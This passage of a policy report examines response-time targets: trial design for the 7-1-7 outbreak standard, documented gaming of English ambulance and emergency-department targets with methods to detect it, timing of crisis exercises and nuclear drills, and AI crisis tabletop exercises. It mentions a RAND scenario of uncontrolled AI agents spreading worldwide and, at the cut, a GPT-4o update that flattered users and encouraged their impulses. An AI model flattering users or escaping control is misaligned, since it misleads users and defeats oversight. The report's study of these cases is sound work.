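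The trial would need many outbreaks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p1 to p2 in the share that meet the target, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / (p2 − p1)²

outbreaks. For a rise from 40% to 55%, that is 170 per group. Outbreaks in the same district tend to go similarly well or badly, so each extra one adds less information. Researchers allow for this by multiplying n by

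1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of outbreaks per district and ρ measures how alike they are. With 10 outbreaks per district and a ρ of 0.1, the total for both groups rises from 340 to about 650. Liberia has roughly 90 events a year, so it would need seven years on its own. A stepped-wedge trial needs a more complicated calculation, but the scale suggests that several countries would have to take part together.

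An independent team should date outbreaks the same way in every district, starting before the first district adopts 7-1-7. Otherwise the districts using 7-1-7 would have better records, and the trial might measure record-keeping instead of speed.

The trial should also measure illness and deaths across the whole population, not just the size of each outbreak. A district with better surveillance will find more small outbreaks, which lowers the average size even if it prevents no cases. Detecting a change in deaths would take an even larger trial than detecting a change in response times, because a few big outbreaks cause so many of the deaths.

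A cheaper option is to test a specific fix in a randomised trial, for example by giving some districts a fund like Nigeria's. The trial could show whether quick access to money speeds up the response and, with enough outbreaks, whether fewer people fall ill. It would not show whether officials need 7-1-7 to discover that they would benefit from such a fund.

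## Preventing the gaming of response-time targets

A response-time score depends on the times people record, so those who expect to be judged by a time limit can meet it by responding faster or by changing what they record. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, use the word "gaming" for meeting a target without achieving its purpose, and for letting performance decline where nobody measures it. Some of the best-documented cases come from England, where National Health Service (NHS) managers could lose their jobs for missing time limits.

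### Eight minutes to reach a patient

In 1996 the government gave England's ambulance services until March 2001 to reach 75% of category A calls, the ones that might be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. A health regulator later said that meeting the target could save up to 1,800 people under 75 who had acute heart attacks each year.

Only 3 of the 32 ambulance trusts (the NHS organisations that run the services) met the 8-minute target in 2000–01. From 2002 the government published a rating of zero to three stars for each trust, and a trust that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got no stars. Managers had reason to worry about getting no stars, because when the government first rated hospitals, in 2001, 12 got none and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009)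 reports that 26 of 31 trusts met the target by 2004–05.

The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the NHS, looked at how those times were distributed. In accurate records, the number of calls falls gradually and a little unevenly as response times get longer. Some trusts instead had a spike at 8 minutes and a sudden drop just after. The Commission concluded that staff in about a third of trusts had "corrected" times, so that calls answered in slightly more than 8 minutes appeared to have met the target. One trust had a spike at every whole minute, but that was because its staff often entered rounded times.

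The alterations added between 2% and 6% to recorded performance, according to Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003). The share of category A calls that London's ambulance service reached in time rose from 40% to 75.1%, so altered times alone can't explain its improvement. But the estimate doesn't cover other ways to improve a score.

One way to game ambulance response-time targets was to start the clock late. The official clock started when staff had established the details of the call, which left room for interpretation. Whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, and the Department of Health later audited all 31 trusts. Six had broken the recording rules, according to 4NI's *Ambulance response times 'wrong'* (2006). Some had started the clock too late, and some had used computers whose clocks showed different times.

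Another way to game the target was to change which calls counted. Trusts decided for themselves what was life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls they put in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Suppose a trust has 1,000 category A calls and reaches 650 of them in time, or 65%. If it moves 134 of the late calls to a less urgent category, it has reached 650 out of 866, or 75%, and every recorded time is still accurate. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues did this, but the Commission found hard evidence of it only once. The 2006 audit found that some trusts had changed a call's category after the job was finished.

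Trusts could also improve their scores without altering the records. Some allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more patients within 8 minutes. Those patients did get help sooner, but people in the countryside waited longer.

Exposure didn't always stop the cheating. The Commission had found Wiltshire's ambulance service to be one of the worst offenders. Auditors later discovered that its control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, after at least two changes of leadership.

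Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same target without star ratings, and each reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that a target changes behaviour only if missing it damages an organisation's reputation. The comparison supports their conclusion, though Wales also had old ambulances and inflexible shifts. But the pressure that seems to have made English ambulances faster also gave staff a reason to alter the recorded times.

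### Four hours in the emergency department

Hospitals had four hours from a patient's arrival in the emergency department to admit, discharge or transfer the patient. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer. Under the star ratings, the figure fell to 5.3% by the spring of 2004.

Some hospitals got there by moving or relabelling the waits. Bevan and Hood describe several methods:

- Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when officials were measuring performance.
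- They kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering. This also kept the ambulances from answering other calls.
- A related target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for patients who needed one. Some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients may misremember, and some may have counted time spent in an ambulance outside, but a gap of 19 percentage points still needed an explanation.

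An eye clinic at one large hospital met its limit on waiting times for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no such limit. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

### Did the four-hour limit save lives?

Despite these cases, the best study of the four-hour target found that it did more good than harm. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, analysed 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then, hospitals had to deal with 95% of patients within four hours. A hospital that missed this target in any week paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed more than four hours, which was more than twice its average income per patient.

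A very large number of patients left just before four hours. To find out what the limit had changed, the researchers needed to know how long patients would have stayed without it. They had no comparison group, because the limit applied to every hospital, and no good records from before it began. So they used bunching analysis, which estimates the missing comparison from waits that the limit probably didn't affect:

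1. Count the patients in each 10-minute band of waiting time.
2. Set aside the bands from 180 to 400 minutes, where the limit may have changed how long people stayed.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining bands and continue it across the gap.
4. Compare the curve with the real counts in the gap.

The curve had the form

n(w) = b0 + b1w + b2w² + … + b10w¹⁰

where w is the waiting time and n(w) is the expected number of patients. The researchers chose 180 minutes by looking at where the distribution changed. They then adjusted the upper end of the gap until the extra patients before four hours equalled the missing patients after it, which gave 400 minutes. Within the gap, patients left 21 minutes sooner on average than the curve predicted. Those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours left 59 minutes sooner.

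Measuring the effect on deaths was harder. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. If a hospital moves some of them to just before the limit, the death rate there rises even if their care is unchanged. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate that this mixing alone would produce:

expected rate = p × (rate for patients who would have left in time anyway) + (1 − p) × (rate for patients who would have left late)

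where p is the share who would have left in time anyway. The real death rate within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points below the expected rate, a reduction of 14%. After a year the reduction was about 3%.

The limit distorted medical decisions too. Hospitals admitted 12% more of these patients than expected, but the extra admissions led to no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital. Many of these admissions were probably made just to meet the limit. The government still paid for them, and total costs rose by about 5%. Gruber and colleagues estimate a cost of $43,000 for each year of life saved, assuming the benefit lasts one year and causes no later costs.

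They also tested whether the faster treatment or the extra admissions had saved the patients, and two results point to faster treatment. Among patients with more serious conditions, the limit cut waits by more and prevented more deaths, but it didn't increase admissions by more. When hospital wards were crowded, the limit led to fewer extra admissions, yet its effect on deaths was about the same.

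The estimate for deaths assumes that patients who left sooner because of the limit were similar to those who still stayed past four hours, which the data can't fully test. If staff hurried the easier cases through and left the sicker ones waiting, the expected death rate would be too high, and the limit would appear to save lives when it didn't. The researchers compared the two groups on characteristics that a target can't change, and found them similar in age and in how often they arrived by ambulance. Patients who left sooner had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small. Staff may still have acted on signs of illness that aren't in the records, but these checks make the result fairly convincing. Gruber and colleagues published the study in 2023 with the same estimates of 21 minutes and 14%.

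The hospital records showed little evidence of falsification. Accurately recorded waiting times in minutes should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and fewer than 1% of the records looked wrong on this test. The test would miss a clerk who took exactly 20 minutes off a wait, because the last digit wouldn't change. But 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than 2 percentage points in 2011–12, when missing it cost them money, which is hard to explain if they could falsify times freely.

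In 2022 NHS England planned to abolish the four-hour target. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, argued against this because waits much longer than four hours increase deaths among patients who need admission. The four-hour limit survived, but NHS England asked hospitals to meet it for a smaller share of patients than before, 78% in March 2026.

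### Rebuilding the ambulance target

The 8-minute ambulance target lasted until 2017. In 2009–10, services reached 74.3% of category A calls in time, with individual services ranging from 70.8% to 78.3%, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011). But services often sent several vehicles to the same incident, which led to millions of unnecessary journeys.

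The rules encouraged this waste. By the mid-2010s almost half of emergency calls had an 8-minute limit. For most of them the clock started within 60 seconds, even if the call handler didn't yet know what was wrong, so controllers sent vehicles early and cancelled the ones they didn't need. A paramedic in a car could stop the clock for a patient who needed an ambulance, and the remaining wait for the ambulance went unmeasured. Less urgent calls had no national limit. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017) says some patients waited six hours or more.

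The medical case for the limit was also narrow. In *Ambulance Response Programme*, an independent University of Sheffield evaluation, Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017) found evidence that arriving within 8 minutes improved survival only for cardiac arrest, which accounts for 0.6% of emergency calls.

The new ambulance system gives call handlers up to 240 seconds to assess a call before the clock starts. They first ask three questions to identify likely cardiac arrests, for which the clock starts at once. Every call that needs a vehicle falls into one of four categories, each with its own time limit. If the patient has to go to hospital, the clock stops only when a vehicle that can take them there arrives. The health secretary approved the system for all of England in July 2017, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 13th July 2017* (2017).

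NHS England also replaced the 75% cut-off with average times and 90th percentiles. Small alterations to recorded times barely change an average. Suppose a service reaches 71% of its 1,000 calls within 8 minutes, and staff take 20 seconds off the recorded times of 50 calls that just missed the limit. The score rises to 76%, but the average falls by only 1 second. Unlike most security teams, an ambulance service has enough cases for its average to be fairly stable.

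A 90th-percentile target gives much less protection against gaming, because it is still a cut-off. Turner's *How we remodelled ambulance services in England* gives the targets as 7 minutes on average for the most urgent calls and two hours for 90% of category 3 calls. Staff can still turn a category 3 failure into a pass by recording 2 hours 1 minute as 1 hour 59 minutes. But the limit now covers 90% of patients instead of 75%, so a service can ignore fewer of them.

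Turner and colleagues compared services piloting the longer assessment time with four that kept the old rule. Of 30 indicators, 23 improved, and the few that got worse concerned less urgent calls. The pilot services sent fewer vehicles to each call, which would free a vehicle about 10,000 times a week across England. They reported no serious safety incidents linked to the change in almost 21 months.

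One of the improvements was that services reached 6.6% more of the second most urgent group of calls within 8 minutes, but the clock for those calls now started later. The extra assessment added as much as a minute to their real response times. In the West Midlands, one group of category 2 patients waited an average of 10 minutes 48 seconds from the start of the call, but only 8 minutes 57 seconds by the official clock. Starting the clock late officially is better than doing it secretly, and there was a good reason for it here, but services should publish both figures.

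There is less evidence for the new categories. Three services tried them without a comparison group, and Turner and colleagues say they can't tell whether the new categories are better than the old ones. The new limits have also been hard to meet. The standard for category 2 calls is an average of 18 minutes, but NHS England's goal for 2025–26 was 30 minutes.

### How to check for gaming

An auditor can start by plotting the recorded times in the smallest unit available. In the next table, an invented ambulance service receives 1,000 urgent calls and reaches 700 of them within 8 minutes. The expected numbers come from the calls on either side of the limit.

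| Response time | Expected calls | If staff alter 60 late times | If staff reclassify 60 late calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 minutes | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 7 to 8 minutes | 120 | **180** | 120 |
| 8 to 9 minutes | 110 | **50** | **50** |
| 9 to 10 minutes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share within 8 minutes | 70% | 76% | 74.5% |

When staff alter the recorded times of late calls, those calls appear as a spike just before the limit. Reclassifying late calls removes them without creating a spike, so an auditor who looks only for a spike will overlook this practice.

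The Commission for Health Improvement used a simpler test. It fitted a line to the number of calls between 7 and 8 minutes and used it to predict how many there should be between 8 and 9. Any altered calls are already in the data used for the prediction, so they can make it too high. Bunching analysis avoids this problem by leaving out the data just either side of the limit.

A spike shows that people responded to the limit, but it doesn't show how. The hospital spike came mostly from patients who really left before four hours. To tell real effort from altered records, an auditor needs a second source of timing data that the people being judged don't control. This could be the telephone company's record of the call and the vehicle's satellite tracking for an ambulance, or a survey of patients for a hospital.

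The auditor should then take a random sample of cases and trace each time back to the original record. Whenever somebody changes a time, the system should keep the old value, the person's name and the reason. In 2002, England's Audit Commission spot-checked waiting lists at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Nobody checked the data systematically, and Bevan and Hood suggest the cynical explanation that ministers had little reason to look because they wanted good figures as much as managers did. The auditor should therefore not report to anyone who benefits from a high score.

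To check for gaming through reclassification, the system should keep the first category that staff gave each case, and the auditor should calculate the score with both the first and the final categories. A big difference between the two scores, or between the shares of urgent cases at similar organisations, is a reason to investigate.

It also helps to measure the outcome that the target is meant to improve. If ambulances really reach cardiac arrests sooner, more patients' hearts should start beating again. If the recorded times improve but survival doesn't, the times may be wrong, or speed may matter less than people thought.

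Bevan and Hood would also make the checks less predictable, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is on. They recommend unannounced visits too, since staff often tell inspectors things that the data don't show. The definitions should stay predictable, so that honest staff know what to record.

### Which 7-1-7 dates could somebody choose?

Health officials usually score their own outbreaks against 7-1-7, and many of the dates require judgment, so several of the officials' choices could turn a failure into a pass.

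| What officials choose | How it could improve the score | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence date | They stop looking for earlier patients, or raise the threshold for a common disease | Fix thresholds in advance, and have outsiders search clinic registers |
| Detection date | They pick whichever record makes both intervals fit | Keep a copy of the earliest record |
| Notification date | They date it to a formal report instead of an earlier phone call, which shortens the response interval | Compare the sender's log with the recipient's |
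| Response dates | They mark a late action "N/A", or count a token first step as its start | Require a written reason for each "N/A", and get the laboratory's own dates |
| Events to score | They leave out a slow outbreak, or treat it as part of an earlier one | Compare the scored events with laboratory results and the log of alerts |

The detection date is the easiest to misuse because it ends one interval and starts the next. Suppose an outbreak emerges on 3 March, a nurse records it on 6 March, and the clinic reports it on 11 March. Detection took 3 days, which meets the 7-day limit, but notification took 5 days, which misses the 1-day limit. If an official gives the detection date as 10 March, the intervals become 7 days and 1 day, and both meet their limits. Any outbreak reported within 8 days of emergence can be made to meet both limits this way. An official who could also choose the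 notification date could make any outbreak meet all three limits if the last action came within 15 days of emergence.

Plotting the results is less useful here than it was for ambulances. A country with 40 outbreaks a year has too few to show a clear spike at 7 days. Even in a large dataset, a spike could have an innocent cause, because clinics that report weekly and patients who say they fell ill "a week ago" both produce a lot of 7s. If there is a similar spike at 14 days, where officials have no target to meet, these reporting habits are the likelier explanation. For most countries, tracing a random sample of dates back to the original documents will reveal more.

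Bevan and Hood argue that the amount of gaming depends on motive as well as opportunity. 7-1-7 currently gives officials little motive, because missing the target leads only to a review, which a false date would make less useful. Some organisations report their own failures even when doing so harms them. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme, and it stopped the operations before the government could withdraw its approval.

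Such honesty may not last if it puts organisations at a disadvantage. Bevan and Hood warn that when targets carry rewards and penalties, honest organisations see others do well by gaming and start to copy them. If the Pandemic Fund paid countries for meeting 7-1-7, instead of just counting those that use it, a health ministry that searched hard for the first patient could lose money to one that didn't. Companies already have a similar motive for gaming when they can delay the start of a legal time limit.

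Targets without consequences also carry a risk, as the ambulance services outside England showed. Countries could reduce it by publishing the fixes they promised after each review and whether they finished them on time. This puts some pressure on officials without rewarding them for reporting a convenient date, though they may then promise only easy fixes. A funder that wants to pay for speed should first have an independent team date the outbreaks, and should pay for shorter average times so that being a day over or under a limit makes little difference. It shouldn't base each country's next target on its latest result, because Soviet factory managers with targets like that learned to beat the plan by only a little.

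## Timing decisions in crisis exercises

In most crises nobody records decision latency, so it is harder to check than an ambulance service's times, which an auditor can compare with telephone records. Ministers may hear a warning in a phone call and move towards a decision over several days without announcing it. A choice to wait often leaves no record. People also have a reason not to write down when they were warned, because after a disaster that date shows how long they took to act.

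In an exercise, the organisers send the warning themselves, so they know exactly when it arrived. They can also put observers beside the people who have to act on it.

### Scripts, observers and right answers

Organisers first write a script of timed messages, which emergency planners call injects. Here is a short one for an invented water company that supplies 40,000 people:

| Time | Message | Recipient | Expected action |
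|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | One water sample contains an industrial solvent | Duty engineer | Order a second test |
| 09:20 | The second test finds the solvent at a dangerous level | Duty engineer | Call the director |
| 09:35 | A journalist asks about strange-tasting water | Press officer | Tell the duty engineer |
| 10:00 | A hospital has bottled water for only six hours | Operations room | Tell the director |

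Each message should go only to the person who would receive it in a real emergency. If the organisers brief everyone together, nobody has to pass the warning on, and the observers can't time that step.

The observers need definitions that leave little room for judgment. "We should probably warn people" is not a decision, but "send the warning to the northern district now" is. A choice to wait should count if the director says what the team is waiting for and when it will look at the question again. The observers at the water company might record these times:

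| Milestone | What the observer waits for | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence | The second test result reaches the duty engineer | 09:20 |
| Recognition | Somebody says or writes that the water may be unsafe | 09:26 |
| Warning reaches someone with power to act | The director hears about it | 09:31 |
| Convening | Everyone whose agreement is necessary has joined the call | 09:55 |
| Decision | The director states a choice that others could carry out | 10:20 |
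| Order | The instruction reaches the office that sends public alerts | 10:32 |

Decision latency was 49 minutes, with 24 minutes to convene and 25 to deliberate. The whole process took 72 minutes from the second test result. The company could shorten it by letting the director issue a warning alone, which would remove most of the time spent convening. More training in chemistry would probably save much less time.

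The observers should set their clocks to the same source before they start. The engineer and the director are in different buildings, so if the director hears of the problem 5 minutes after recognition, a clock that runs 3 minutes fast in the director's office would make the delay look like 8 minutes. It also helps to have two observers time the same milestone independently. If they often disagree by several minutes, the milestone's definition is too vague.

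Experts who aren't playing should agree in advance which decisions are acceptable and when each becomes justified. At 09:00 the company has one sample, which somebody in the laboratory may have contaminated, so it would be too early to tell 40,000 people to stop drinking the water. That warning becomes justified at 09:20. In some runs the second test should come back clean, so that issuing no warning is the right decision. Without these false alarms, a team could score well by always ordering the most drastic measure at once.

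A run should count as a success only if the team makes an acceptable decision within the time limit. Organisers can also report average times but should calculate them from acceptable decisions only, because otherwise a quick mistake would improve the average.

### Fifteen minutes in a nuclear control room

American nuclear power plants have the most developed system of this kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them, expects a plant's staff to place any emergency in one of four classes, from an "unusual event" up to a "general emergency". Each plant has a list of the instrument readings and other conditions for each class, so an examiner knows the correct class before a drill begins. In a general emergency, the staff also advise state and local officials whether people nearby should shelter or evacuate.

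A US nuclear plant must be able to classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes, then notify state and local authorities within another 15. The first clock starts when the readings are available to the operators, even if no one has noticed them. This avoids the arguments that arise under incident-reporting laws about when an organization became aware of an incident. In *Attachment 82001.01*, older inspection guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), classification within about 15 minutes was an expectation, but no regulation required it. The NRC made it a requirement in 2011 and told plants not to treat the 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the fault and avoid declaring an emergency.

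Plants report how often their staff meet these standards through an indicator called Drill/Exercise Performance. According to NRC's *Drill Evaluation* (2002), it covers three activities that matter most for risk, namely classification, notification and the development of recommendations to protect the public. The formula is

score = 100 × (successes in the last eight quarters) / (opportunities in the last eight quarters)

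where a success has to be both on time and accurate. A score of at least 90% is green. Below 90% it is white and below 70% it is yellow, and either leads to closer attention from the NRC.

Consider an exercise that escalates through three of the four classes:

| Opportunity | Time taken | Accurate? | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an alert | 9 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify authorities of the alert | 11 minutes | No, the form gave the wrong time of declaration | No |
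| Classify a site area emergency | 17 minutes | Yes | No |
| Notify authorities of it | 8 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Classify a general emergency | 12 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify authorities of it | 10 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Develop a recommendation | 10 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify authorities of the recommendation | 9 minutes | Yes | Yes |

The staff succeeded in 6 of 8 opportunities, or 75%. If they had succeeded in 49 of the other 52 opportunities over the two years, the plant's score would be 55 out of 60, or 92%, which is green. Two more failures among the 60 would have lowered the score to 88%, which is white.

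The indicator is a good model in that it combines speed with accuracy and uses the same standard for drills and real emergencies. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) requires a plant to include every actual emergency declaration and every evaluated exercise. The plant may add other drills that it formally assesses, but it can't later remove one for poor staff performance.

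The score does not show how long anything took, though. A classification after 17 minutes and one after three hours both count as failures. Adding the three activities together can also hide a serious weakness in one of them. If 6 of a plant's 60 opportunities were recommendations to the public, and the staff got all 6 wrong but everything else right, the score would be 90%, which is still green.

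Chance also affects a plant's score. If staff have a 95% chance of success at each of 60 independent opportunities, their plant will still score below 90% about 3% of the time. A plant whose staff have an 85% chance at each will score 90% or more about 18% of the time.

Plants don't all apply the same test of accuracy. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Change to the NEI 99-02 Text for the Drill/Exercise Performance Indicator* (2018) points out that notification forms differ between sites. One site may have to check the accuracy of an entry that isn't on another site's form, which gives it one more chance to fail.

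The published results are favourable but of limited use. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* reports that all of the NRC's performance indicators had improved over 20 years. The institute is the industry's trade association, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Staff may also have improved more at drills than at real emergencies. The NRC could test this by comparing times from drills with times from real declarations, though serious emergencies are rare.

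In 2026 the NRC decided that its inspectors should review plants' evaluations of their drills every two years instead of every year, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). This was part of a set of changes that the NRC expects to cut its routine inspection hours by about 38%. It cites the industry's consistently strong performance as a reason. But plants assess many of their own drills, so the NRC will now rely more on their honesty. A plant that wanted a higher score could add easy drills.

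The indicator may also change. NRC staff began reviewing all performance indicators after an executive order in May 2025 directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens. In 2026 the NRC also proposed making performance-based emergency planning available to every type of reactor. Under this approach, a plant demonstrates that it can carry out certain tasks and has more freedom in how it does them.

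For such plants, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023) suggested counting failures instead of calculating a percentage. A plant would be rated green if it missed no more than one objective in eight quarters, and yellow if it missed two or more. This would stop easy successes from hiding failures, but it would penalise plants for practising more. A plant that failed 2 of 100 attempts would be yellow, while one that failed 1 of 10 would be green. A fairer version would fix the number of scored attempts and treat any further drills as training.

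The indicator covers only the plant's part of the emergency response, so even a perfect score doesn't show how long state and local officials take to decide whether to evacuate.

### Sixty minutes to assemble

Officials can't decide much until they have assembled, and a drill can measure how long that takes without using a scenario. The CDC funds emergency planning in American health departments, and its *PHEP Performance Measures Guidance* (2010) includes measures for notifying staff and for assembling them. The assembly measure applies to staff the department has chosen in advance to lead parts of a response. It is the time from when an official begins calling them in to when the last of them reports for duty. The target was 60 minutes or less.

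The last leader to arrive determines the result, just as the last of the seven early response actions to be completed does in 7-1-7. If a department has eight leaders and each has a 95% chance of arriving within the hour, all eight will do so only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Calling an equally reliable deputy for each role at the same time would raise the chance of filling every role to 98%. That assumes the leader's and deputy's delays are unrelated, which would not be true in a snowstorm.

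More detailed records help explain a slow result. CDC's *Emergency Operations Center (EOC) Activations*, a reporting form, suggests evidence that includes when calls and acknowledgements were complete and what percentage of staff were available. If half the leaders didn't answer their phones, a department may need a better alert system. If they all answered within five minutes but were then delayed by traffic, the department should let them join by video.

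The drill gives an unusually clean measure of how long a team takes to convene, and a health department can repeat it several times a year, but it doesn't measure the decision that follows. The timing takes little work on its own, though it is usually part of a larger reporting system. CDC's *Performance Measure Specifications and Implementation Guidance* estimates that the programme's reporting in 2024–2028 takes 3,168 hours a year for each response, about a year and a half of one person's work.

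### What happened in the AI exercises

Governments have reason to practise for AI emergencies in particular. A major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity centre and its AI Security Institute are working out how to respond to such an incident.

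Most AI exercises so far have been tabletop exercises, in which players discuss a scenario instead of carrying out their real tasks. One of the first took place in June 2024, when CISA brought more than 50 AI experts to Microsoft's offices in Virginia for four hours. Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir also sent people, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA kept the scenario secret but said it concerned how companies and the government could share information. It has since held a second exercise, described in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

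More kinds of people have taken part in these exercises since then. For *AI National Security Scenarios*, the Canadian research institute CIGI and the office that supports Canada's prime minister spent a day on scenarios with people from government, universities and business. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* that members of the US Congress considered how to respond to Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure in a simulated crisis over Taiwan.

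RAND, an American research organisation, has the largest programme of AI crisis simulations. It has run hundreds of them, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. Players played senior officials on the US National Security Council and had two hours to advise the president.

In the first half, a cyberattack had hijacked vehicles, drones and robots and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. Players thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and that in that case the United States should prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China to shut down networks. They couldn't do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres the attacker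 might have compromised. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

Smith and colleagues report no decision times, although this setup would have suited measuring them because four groups faced almost the same situation. The notetakers' task was to record the main issues, the capabilities players wanted and the plans players thought the government should write. Smith and colleagues say that this kind of exercise is meant to explore an uncertain problem. They also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which would have made times slightly harder to compare.

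The design also leaves out the stages that may take longest. A facilitator playing the national security adviser had already convened the meeting, so the convening interval was zero. Players who wanted to know who was behind the attack got the answer when the script moved forward a week. In a real crisis, officials might spend that week arguing over weak evidence or act on the wrong theory.

RAND's other exercises led to similar kinds of findings. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That might shorten the time to detection, but it would not reduce the time officials take to decide after a warning.

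The best evidence that governments could be slow to make decisions in an AI crisis comes from *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In the exercises, 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. Criminals in the scenario were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had the government's public backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. International negotiations were also too slow to help during the crisis.

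The published summary doesn't include how long the officials spent debating whether they were in a crisis. An agreed threshold would be a small improvement if they lost 10 minutes, but among the most valuable things for governments to prepare if they lost most of the session. An observer could measure the lost time by noting when players first proposed a response and when they stopped returning to the question of whether they were in a crisis. Running the same scenario with another group that had a threshold would then show how much time the threshold saved.

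In a US Army exercise, executives from 14 technology companies and members of Cyber Command faced AI-driven attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than a human could keep up, according to Breaking Defense. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, asked whether the amount of human involvement should depend on the situation. When people are too slow to approve each response, it is more useful to time the earlier decision to let software act without them.

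AI companies also rehearse for crises but publish little about it. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been planning for the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment. The planning it describes is mainly about educating members of Congress, which takes different skills from stopping a dangerous model quickly.

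The public accounts of these exercises generally list the participants and topics. They don't give the time from warning to decision, so they provide no baseline for a government to improve on.

### How exercise times differ from real ones

Recognition looks too fast in exercises because players know that something is about to happen. A duty officer who would normally dismiss a strange report as a sensor fault will take it seriously on the morning of an exercise. Organisers can largely fix this by sending the first message without notice during an ordinary working day. They still have to mark it as part of an exercise so that nobody alerts the public by mistake, and players can tell from the marking that the report matters. Mixing in routine reports with the same marking over several weeks makes the important one harder to pick out.

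An unannounced drill is most useful for measuring how long people take to convene. It can take place at night or on a public holiday, when the minister may be travelling and the person who keeps the contact list may be on leave. Ordinary tabletop exercises can't measure this interval because participants know the date weeks in advance.

Senior people often send deputies to exercises, or don't come. In the four RAND runs that Smith and colleagues describe, current or former senior officials filled 7 of the 50 places and analysts filled 33. One group of 12 had nine junior analysts and no senior officials. Analysts may decide faster than a cabinet would because they have no departments to defend, or more slowly because they don't know what powers they have.

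Surprise helps here only if the organisers call the people who would have to decide in a real emergency, and if they record who answers. A deputy's answer should count if the deputy would also take the real call and has the power to act. If the deputy has to find the minister first, the clock should keep running. Nuclear plants partly address this problem with a second indicator, which tracks how many of their key emergency staff have taken part in drills.

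Compressed time is a separate problem, which giving no notice doesn't solve. A two-hour exercise with two briefings leaves less than an hour for each decision. Players will nearly always decide within that time because the session is ending, so the timetable partly determines the result. Organisers who want a realistic deliberation time have to run the exercise in real time and allow players to adjourn, ask for more evidence or go home without deciding. If players go home undecided, the organisers should keep the run in the results and record that the decision took longer than the exercise.

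Nobody has found a good way to reproduce the political damage a decision can do. In the European scenario, acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. Players discussed this at length, but none of them would have lost an election over it. A participant in a NATO simulation made the same point about emotional pressure in the Financial Times' *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation*, contrasting a practice scenario with the intensity of a real war. Organisers can add angry phone calls from company executives or make the minister record a public statement, but everybody knows that the consequences end with the exercise.

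Officials in an exercise don't face the political pressure of a real crisis, so their deliberation times are probably too short. A government that takes 40 minutes to decide in a drill shouldn't promise to be as fast in a crisis. The times are more reliable for comparing two ways of organising the same decision. If officials with a written threshold decide in half the time of similar officials without one, the missing pressure is unlikely to explain the difference, because neither group felt it.

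## How long recent AI incidents took from first sign to action

Exercises haven't produced published decision times for AI emergencies, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published dated accounts of real incidents. Four of them have enough dates to score on the six-milestone timeline:

- In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. It withdrew the update within days.
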